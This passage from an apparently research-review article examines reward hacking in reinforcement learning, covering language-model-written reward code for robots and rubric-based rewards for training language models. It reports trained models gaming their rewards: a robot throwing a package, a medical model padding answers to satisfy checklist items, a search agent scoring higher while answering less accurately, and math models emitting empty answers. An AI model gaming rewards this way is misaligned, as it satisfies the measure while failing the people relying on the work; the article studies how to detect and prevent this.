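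### What the warnings contributed

The model might improve its reward code simply because it gets another attempt, or because the prompt tells it which mistakes to avoid. Wang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by varying what the model received between attempts.

| Information sent to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
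| The same, plus a general list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about its own reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Giving the model another attempt with only the numbers improved results on KeyCorridor only slightly. Most of the gain on that task came from adding a fixed list of instructions, such as not to reward the agent for every step. The specific warnings may have helped further, but the last two rows don't differ significantly on either task. A designer could get much of the benefit by putting the list in the first prompt.

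The hacking warning can also be wrong. Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door, and the agent has learned to collect both rewards but hasn't yet found the goal. Its average reward is about 1 and its success rate is zero, so the software warns of hacking even though the shaping is working.

When Wang and colleagues switched off this warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, which they take as a sign of false alarms. But they ran each condition only three times. In the same experiment, switching off a different warning should have had no effect, because that warning needs more than 1,000 episodes to appear and each trial had 500. Success still fell from 71% to 18%. If chance can move the result by 53 points, a gain of 29 points is weak evidence of false alarms.

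The evidence of false alarms is much clearer for the running and hopping robots. These tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero and issued the hacking warning in every round. The model responded by removing useful reward terms. A new rule that checked whether the return was falling stopped these alarms, but still didn't clearly improve on one-shot code. On the hopping robot, training for longer on the standard reward worked much better than either version of the refinement.

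In the strictest test, Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same full description of the environment, advice about common failures and starting reward. One agent trained on the starting reward and the other on the refined reward. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of three models on two tasks.

| Model and task | First reward | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
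| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose after refinement, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. This doesn't show that refinement has no effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement helped in four pairs of runs and made no difference in the other six. With only four pairs that differ, the test can't give a p-value below 0.125, however large the improvements are. Some of the first rewards were also too good to leave much room for improvement.

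The table shows how much the first prompt and the model matter. Haiku's first rewards for the larger DoorKey succeeded 58% of the time with the basic prompt and 79% with the fuller one, and the stronger models did better still. A small Eureka-style search with the same number of requests and training episodes did at least as well as refinement with warnings, averaging 98% on the larger DoorKey and 62% on KeyCorridor, though neither difference was significant. Generated rewards can therefore be unreliable at first and still become good after modest testing, and the exact method of revision may matter less than having a sound measure of success to test against.

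### Human and generated rewards on the same tasks

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) examined how robots behaved as well as how often they succeeded. It compared rewards from humans, Eureka and the paper's own system, RDA, on 12 tabletop tasks and four tasks for a humanoid robot. GPT-5 wrote the rewards for both automatic systems. Eureka revised them using numerical feedback alone, while RDA also had the model watch the robot, score each part of the task and describe what had gone wrong.

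A separate model, GPT-4.1, then rated videos for how well the robots followed their instructions. The table shows these ratings and the success rates on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: rating | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

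On the humanoid tasks, Eureka and RDA succeeded about equally often, but Eureka's robots followed their instructions less well. One task was to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package instead. The success check tested only whether the package reached the target, so throwing counted as a success. Eureka's original results couldn't reveal this weakness of a human-supplied measure.

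RDA's first rewards had a similar problem. The robot leaned on the package with its torso, which gave a success rate of 100% but a rating of only 0.30. The model noticed that the reward for moving the package outweighed the reward for touching it with both hands. In the revised code, the reward for forward motion is

forward reward = (reward for the package's speed) × (smaller of the two hand-contact scores)

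Each hand's contact score falls towards zero as the hand moves away from the package. The speed reward is at most 1, so however fast the robot pushes, the product can't exceed the lower of the two contact scores. The model also raised the weight on hand contact. After further revisions the rating reached 0.68, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the product.

RDA's code can contain classic errors too. One early reward, for plugging in a charger, had a term worth 8 points for success and seven others that could add up to 6.8 points per step. The prompt had asked for a one-time bonus, but the code gives the 8 points on every step the charger is in place. Whether this does harm depends on a setting outside the code. It is harmless if the episode continues after success, but if success ended the episode, the robot could earn more by holding the charger just outside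 the socket. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Lee and colleagues used, waiting there forever is worth up to 6.8/0.05 = 136 points, while the successful step is worth at most 14.8. RDA eventually solved this task in every run, so the problem either never arose or disappeared during revision.

The ratings favour RDA somewhat, because one language model chose RDA's rewards by watching videos and another then graded them in much the same way. The scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues describe dividing a score of 1 to 5 by 5, which can't give less than 0.2, yet they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task. A low rating also doesn't necessarily indicate reward hacking, since a robot that falls over before reaching the package gets a poor rating without exploiting its reward. The human-written rewards for the humanoid rarely led to success.

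A brief literature search found no study comparing how often agents hack human-written and generated rewards on the same tasks. Existing comparisons mostly report success rates, which can hide hacking among both successes and failures. The thrown package counts as a success, while an agent that circles for points counts as a failure, just like one that never learned to move. Lee and colleagues report that a follow-up to Eureka found that asking the model to consider safety made its rewards harder to hack, but the follow-up compared two kinds of generated reward.

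Current evidence gives no good reason to assume that either language models or human experts write safer reward code. Language models have written terms that give a reward for every step and distance terms with the wrong sign, and human experts made both mistakes in the studies of reward designers. A language model can write and test hundreds of reward functions, which removes many faults that lower the measured score but may select for faults that raise it.

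Hungry Thirsty, the small task on which 16 of 30 experts submitted a faulty reward, would suit a direct comparison of people and language models. Its true objective is known, agents train on it quickly, and a program can check whether a reward encodes the task. Researchers could give both groups the same description and number of training runs, withhold the true score, and count how often agents trained on each group's rewards stay at the water and drink.

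## Experiments on adding up scores when training language models

To test whether adding up scores causes reward hacking, researchers have to keep the criteria fixed and change only the rule that combines their scores. Rubrics make this easy, because a judge can score the same checklist one criterion at a time, in groups or as a whole. In the main experiment of this kind, on medical advice, changing the rule recovered about a third of the quality lost in training.

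### A higher score and worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. Each training prompt came with a checklist, usually of 20 to 30 criteria. A judge model decided whether the response met each one. The reward was the weighted sum of these yes-or-no scores, divided by the sum of the positive weights and kept between 0 and 1.

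In one prompt, a user had neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The checklist gave 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user had just said.

The researchers tested the trained model on HealthBench, a public collection of medical conversations, using two measures scored from 0 to 100. Coverage uses criteria written for each conversation, the same kind as in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that practising physicians wrote and that were not used in training. One of these criteria is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

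Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. When the researchers repeated the training, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was nearly 11,000 characters long and failed both physician criteria for that case. Published work usually reports only coverage, and by that measure the training succeeded.

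### What each criterion is worth

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model meets each criterion, and let W be the sum of the positive weights. If we ignore the limits at 0 and 1, the expected reward is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / W

Raising p₁ by a small amount raises the expected reward by w₁/W times that amount, whatever the other probabilities are. The same holds for every criterion. If a reminder to drink water has the same weight as the decision whether to send someone to hospital, an equal increase in either probability adds the same expected reward, although the reminder is much easier to get right.

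The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts the checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what to do next. A group earns points only if the response meets all its criteria. If the criteria hold independently of each other, a group with total weight w contributes

(w/W) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

to the expected reward. The rate for the first criterion is then (w/W) × p₂ × … × pₙ, so it depends on how likely the others are to hold.

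Suppose a 10-point rubric includes a group of four criteria worth 1 point each. The model makes the right decision about hospitalization 20% of the time and meets each of the other three criteria 90% of the time.

| Criterion | Rate under a sum | Rate in an all-or-nothing group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision about hospital | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Each easy criterion | 0.10 | 0.065 |

Grouping makes the hard criterion worth more than four times as much as an easy one. But if the model met each of the other three criteria only 20% of the time, the rate for the hospital decision would fall to 0.003. A model that does badly on everything therefore gets almost no signal from the group.

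These calculations assume yes-or-no scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that with graded scores, criteria with equal weights can still have different effective weights. If a judge gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the sum. Yes-or-no scores avoid this, but they produce many ties, and tied responses provide no training signal.

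ProRubric checked the incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming one more checklist item, without discussing it, raised the summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when an answer was paraphrased without altering its meaning.

When the judge scored the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, naming an item no longer helped. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, or 2.2 with ProRubric, probably because most of the groups had already failed and the score had little room to fall.

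### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers then trained models with different rewards.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
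| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The all-or-nothing groups are the cleanest test because the wording of the criteria stayed the same. They recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the sum had lost, and the worst of the three runs with these groups beat the best run with the sum. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

Besides changing the grouping, ProRubric has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph and add a failure clause. This clause names something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

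Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point, so long answers were not the main cause of the fall.

The test of different weights is less conclusive. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have risen from about 14% of the available points to about 38%, and a response could still have earned more than 60% of the points without meeting any of them. The experiment therefore rules out one sensible set of weights, but not a weight large enough to make the critical criteria outweigh everything else.

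In a further control, the researchers penalised the model for moving away from its untrained behaviour. With the sum, a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little. ProRubric with a weaker penalty had higher coverage, at 30.5, with appropriateness of 48.0. Before these runs, the researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead the sum by at least 5 points of appropriateness under the strong penalty, but it led by 4.3.

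### The part of the loss that remains

Models trained with each reward in the table scored at least 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to summing across groups, which still lets a model make up for failing one group by passing another.

One of its controls put the whole checklist into a single ProRubric group, so that no other group could make up for a failure, and appropriateness was still only 36.9. Compensation between groups therefore can't explain most of the remaining loss. Some compensation may still occur within the judge's scoring, because the judge reads one long description and may overlook a failure in an otherwise thorough answer.

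The single group also shows a drawback of strict rules. The researchers trained with GRPO, and with a single group, about two thirds of the sets of responses had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for the usual two to five groups.

Adding one criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as regrouping. The criterion required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, and adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. This fits the rival explanation that rubrics leave out important kinds of failure. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because its requirements are nearly the same as the physicians' criteria.

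The best medical results came from ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Training on example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. It also lowered scores on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge by about 5 points. The comparison is uneven because these models learned from ready-made answers, but it suggests that a rubric score can be good enough for choosing among a few answers and still be unsafe to maximise over hundreds of training steps.

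### Other subjects and other judges

To compare subjects, the researchers scored appropriateness with four general criteria. A response should address the main request first, fit the user's situation, leave out unneeded material, and separate well-supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Change after training with the sum | Change after training with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
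| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, changing only the rule recovered most of the loss. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the rewriting seems to have mattered more there. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a model can't supply just by mentioning a term. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric. The researchers don't know why the sum improved writing.

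The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the grading for both main measures. It scored 0.62 on HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, but appropriateness changed by less than 2 points when another model wrote them.

Appropriateness scores from two other judges also fell and then partly recovered with grouping, but the size of the fall differed. GPT-5.6-luna's score fell from 33.7 to 14.4, while the score from a judge in the same family as the training judge fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. Developers who evaluate a model with a judge from the same family as the training judge may therefore underestimate the damage.

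The researchers also asked two judges to compare answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In dialogue, both judges more often preferred the model trained with the sum, although its appropriateness score had fallen. It lost those points mostly for including unneeded material, and some readers may accept a longer answer if it is more complete.

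### A search agent that earned more by answering less well

Verma describes a search agent whose developer changed the reward rule after seeing the sum fail. The agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered factual questions by searching a fixed collection of text. Its main reward term was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the words of an answer match the reference. The other four terms covered grounding, cost, repeated searches and malformed commands.

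At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of questions on average. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when responses became so long that the software cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The log shows about one search per question at step 1,000, which doesn't fit Verma's claim that the agent learned to search a lot because this made it look diligent. The reward penalised each search, so an agent that searched once and stayed close to what it found would have earned most of the easy points.

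The replacement reward makes the other terms depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + gate × (other terms), where gate = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an answer with an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma chose a smooth gate over a yes-or-no rule so that an almost correct answer still earns some reward for good behaviour.

Invented numbers close to the real accuracies can illustrate the effect. Suppose every answer is either perfect or completely wrong. One agent is right 27% of the time and earns nothing from the other terms. A second agent is right 20% of the time and behaves well enough to earn 0.4 from them.

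| Reward | 27% correct, no extra points | 20% correct, 0.4 extra points |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Gated | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The gate reverses the order, but by a small margin. If the other terms were worth 0.6, the less accurate agent would win again, with a score of 0.29. A gate reduces how much the other terms can make up for low accuracy, but the weights still determine whether accuracy comes first.

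This gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that fails after 20 repeated searches gets the same reward as one that fails after a single search. If the penalties on a correct answer added up to more than about 1.4 points, it would score lower than a wrong answer. For web agents, Verma recommends always applying penalties for malformed commands, unsafe actions and loops, and making only the optional bonuses depend on success.

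### What the search agent's ablations establish

To find out which parts of the new recipe mattered, Verma removed or changed them in separate runs.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone, without the other terms | Collapsed, with excessive searching; stopped at about step 600 |
| Plain sum instead of the gate | Kept training, but did worse |
| Gate with a constant value | Worst of the versions that changed the reward's structure |
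| No Clip-Cov, a method that keeps the model exploring | Kept training, but progress was erratic |

Training with the plain sum didn't collapse in this test, so the sum alone probably doesn't explain the original collapse. Other changes to the recipe may have helped prevent a repeat. Verma similarly concludes that the gate makes training more effective but isn't what prevents collapse.

A reward for correctness alone did collapse, so removing every extra term isn't always safe. Verma's explanation is that F1 stops providing a useful signal once the agent has learned what it can from the questions within its reach, while terms such as grounding and cost still differ between good and bad attempts. The excessive searching has a simpler explanation, which is that nothing in the reward discouraged it. Neither explanation was tested separately.

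Removing the extra terms one at a time would have shown which of them prevented the collapse, but those experiments were incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the cost penalty was on hold at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

These results come from one practitioner's small set of runs. Two evaluations of the same final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not explain the difference. That difference is larger than the clearest sign of hacking, a fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma also calculates that detecting a 5-point difference between two training methods takes about 16 runs of each. The ablation table covers one run per version, which can reveal a collapse but can't reliably rank the versions that didn't collapse.

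### Requirements and prerequisites

Some designers make a few criteria compulsory instead of making the whole reward depend on one measure of correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward starts as a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1. It drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if the response only partly satisfies two or more essential criteria. Under this rule, the medical response with the wrong dose would get zero instead of 4 points out of 9.

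This drawback is greatest when the model rarely meets the essential criteria. Suppose it meets them in 5% of its attempts and training compares eight attempts per prompt. All eight fail about 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them because they all get zero. At a success rate of 20%, this happens only about 17% of the time.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a softer rule in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They note that some criteria make sense only if others hold. For example, a response shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for leaving out a medical disclaimer if it gave no medical advice. A sum doesn't account for these dependencies because it counts each score separately.

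Their system, GEAR, draws a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training. If a criterion has one prerequisite, its adjusted score is

score × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where q is the prerequisite's own score, treated as the probability that it holds, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it fails. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 if the criterion applies only when the other condition holds, as with the disclaimer. With several prerequisites, the system multiplies the score by one such factor for each.

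Suppose a response scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but 0.1 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite. The factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the response gets about 0.25 for its use of evidence, where a plain sum would give 0.9 and a strict gate would give 0.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models on medical, writing and legal tasks and averaged their scores.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
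|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict gates did worse than the sum, probably because judges make mistakes, and with a strict gate one wrong verdict also cancels the criteria that depend on it. If a judge wrongly fails 10% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response passes all five criteria in a group only 59% of the time. In hand-labelled cases, the strict gates kept 23% of the credit that responses deserved, and GEAR kept 65%.

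This result seems to conflict with the ProRubric experiment, where all-or-nothing groups did better than the sum. The ProRubric judge gave a single verdict on each group as a whole, while the strict gates here combined many separate verdicts, which may have made them more sensitive to small errors. No experiment has compared the two methods directly.

Lv and colleagues also wrote the prerequisites into the criteria and went back to a plain sum. Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. The rewording gave a little over half of GEAR's gain, so part of the problem was in the reward terms themselves.

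GEAR takes about 4 milliseconds per response once the judge has finished, but it needs the dependencies worked out for every rubric. People checked 180 of these links and judged 92% valid, but they didn't look for missing links, which would leave undeserved credit in place. GEAR also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The main results are scores on the benchmarks' rubrics, which don't measure hacking directly. In blind comparisons, people preferred GEAR's answers in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical or legal advice was correct.

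### Judging a solution by its worst step

Adding up rewards over time can also cause problems. Some developers train models on mathematics with a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. Reinforcement learning normally adds up these scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest score instead.

Suppose a solution has three sensible planning steps that score 0.5 each and a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. The sum is 1.0 and the minimum is −0.5. A fourth planning step with the same score raises the sum to 1.5 but leaves the minimum unchanged. Under the new rule, the worst step and every step before it get the minimum as their return, and later steps get zero.

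When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum of the scores, it learned to write planning steps without solving the problem. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. When the minimum score was used instead of the sum, the best version of the model reached 49.3%. Training on final answers alone gave 48.3% and took about three times as many training steps as the minimum to reach the same accuracy.

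Taking the minimum delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. At about training step 270, the model began to give empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The process reward model's score for each step of an answer didn't depend on whether anything followed, so it gave these answers high scores, and taking the minimum can't correct a wrong score.

Taking the minimum also changes the incentive for length. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so padding a solution cannot increase the reward, while stopping early may. Cheng and colleagues blame the empty answers on the process reward model, but a sum would at least have rewarded additional good steps. The minimum also makes the reward depend on a single score, so if the process reward model mistakenly scores one step too low, a correct solution can receive a low reward.

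The best result, 53.3%, came from also rewarding correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, and training was stable in that run. But when Cheng and colleagues trained another model with both rewards and doubled the step scores, it collapsed at training step 365, within five steps of the first long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct.

### Limiting how high a reward can go

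A designer can also limit compensation by capping each term, as Andre and Teller did for their football players. The closest experiments with language models cap a single score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, worked with a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score whole responses. Its scores have no upper limit, and very high ones often came from bad responses. They replaced the score r with

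1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The new reward is 0.5 if the two responses score the same and never exceeds 1. Raising the score from the reference level to 2 points above it adds 0.38 to the reward, while going from 4 to 6 points above it adds only 0.016. The model therefore has little to gain from extreme scores.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning and compared its answers with those it gave before the training. After one pass through the data, the model trained with the original reward won 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length, while the model trained with the limited reward won 70.8%.

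The best versions saved during training were almost equal, at 70.5% with the original reward and 69.4% with the limited one. The limit therefore gave developers more time to stop training before the model got worse, but didn't produce a better model. One drawback is that real improvements near the limit also add almost nothing to the reward.

The result may not carry over to rubric training. Fu and colleagues tested one overall score rather than a sum of several terms, and their main experiments used PPO, a method that trains a second network to predict rewards. With GRPO, which has no such network, they saw no reward hacking even without the limit.

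## Experiments with scoring criteria written by language models

Writing a rubric for every training prompt takes a lot of expert time, so developers often have a language model write the criteria. They could also skip the rubric and ask a judge for one overall score. In early comparisons, training on generated criteria produced better models than training on a single score. In a later test, strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't.

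### Criteria compared with a single score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. GPT-4o or o3-mini was given each question with a reference answer and wrote seven or eight criteria on average. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

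One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. Their weights add up to 5.3. A response that gave the wrong dose but met all the other criteria would still earn 4.3/5.3, or 81% of the reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with GRPO. In one version, the judge scored each criterion separately and software added up the scores. In another, the judge read all the criteria together and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked best, beating a mark given without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing criteria for each prompt.

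The reference answers account for part of the gain. In another experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| One mark, judge sees the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with the reference answer | 35.9% |

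A rubric written without the reference answer worked about as well as showing the judge that answer. In another test, the result was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the language model had trouble predicting which mistakes the trained model would make.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, based their scoring criteria on mistakes in actual answers. Several small models answered each of 130,000 instructions taken from real chats. Qwen2.5-72B read the answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned these into yes-or-no requirements with weights from 0 to 100. The same model judged responses against the requirements, with help from short programs for tasks like counting letters. The researchers used the weighted average to choose the better of two responses,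 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs.

| Training signal | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| One score from the same judge | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and AlpacaEval compares its general answers with those of another model. The checklist was the only signal that improved all three scores, although reward models succeeded on individual tests. It also clearly beat a single score from the same judge. Checklists written from the instruction alone, without looking at failed answers, reached only 72.8 on FollowBench.

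In one example, the judge scored translations of a greeting into Spanish. Without the checklist of criteria, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

But the checklists didn't prevent reward hacking. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a requirement to every checklist, with the highest possible weight, that the response address the request directly, without off-topic material and in a suitable tone. They also trained on pairs of responses from the original model. This puts less optimization pressure on the checklist than GRPO, which keeps scoring new answers as the model changes.

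### Opposite verdicts on the same model

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested generated rubrics under that stronger pressure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written criteria. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies, not used in training, checked the results.

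The panel compared the original model with one that had received medical training using the better of two training judges. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

The training judge may have marked criteria as met when they weren't, or the rubric may have left out things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge error by having different judges apply the same rubric, and omissions by having the same judges assess the answers with and without the rubric.

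### Judges that wrongly pass a criterion

For judge error, they looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass, and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly passed criteria)

If newly passed criteria are worth 20 points and all three panel models reject 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

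With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the model was learning to get credit for was wrong in the panel's view. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Training larger models didn't reduce the increase in medicine, which was about 25 points for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

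HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it ended at 31.6%. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and their main evaluation, so their results may include some of this error. It probably doesn't explain all their gains, since even the model trained with the weak judge improved on HealthBench when another model graded it.

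Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 criteria that the judge had wrongly passed into three groups of similar size. In the first, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In the second, the answer only implied the required statement. In the third, the answer covered a related topic but didn't make the exact claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. A rubric writer could prevent some of them by splitting criteria with several parts, but the judge would still have to read the answer precisely.

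### Rubrics that leave failures out

A better judge can't penalise a failure that the rubric doesn't mention. The panel also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. These are the ratings for the medical model trained with the strong judge:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
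| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the criteria reward. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model's answers also became almost three times as long.

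Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more "contains" criteria made more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims didn't rise. The extra errors seem to come from making more claims. This evidence is correlational, with one training run per setting.

The judges without the rubric also had instructions that favoured short answers. They had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness depended on the number of errors, so an answer three times as long would lose marks even if its error rate stayed the same. A different prompt might have produced a smaller disagreement.

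### Missing criteria or adding up

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to the sum. Rescoring saved answers, with the important criteria in all-or-nothing groups, could help to separate these explanations without any new training. If missing criteria are at fault, the worse answers should do well on the important criteria that the rubric lists and still score higher after the regrouping. If the sum is at fault, the worse answers should fail important listed criteria, and the better answers should score higher after the regrouping.

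The published figures contain signs of both. Some criteria forbid particular faults, such as inventing eligibility rules, and the share of these that the model met fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. This group had only 5% of the weight, so the fall lowered the score by about 0.3 points out of 100, while "contains" criteria raised it by about 13. The gain more than compensated for the loss, although a larger weight on the first group might also have prevented the fall. The collapse in conciseness fits the other explanation better, because the rubrics barely penalised padding.

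The clearest way to separate the effects of an incomplete rubric from those of a plain sum would be to train four models, one for each combination of rubric (original or more complete) and scoring method (plain sum or all-or-nothing groups). The medical experiment with ProRubric came close to this. Adding a criterion and regrouping the criteria each helped, so the incomplete rubric and the plain sum were probably both at fault.

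Gunjal and colleagues' best method doesn't settle the question either. A judge that gives one mark for the whole list doesn't have to let success on easy criteria offset a serious failure, but it may also notice faults that the list omits.

### Planting a bias in the judge

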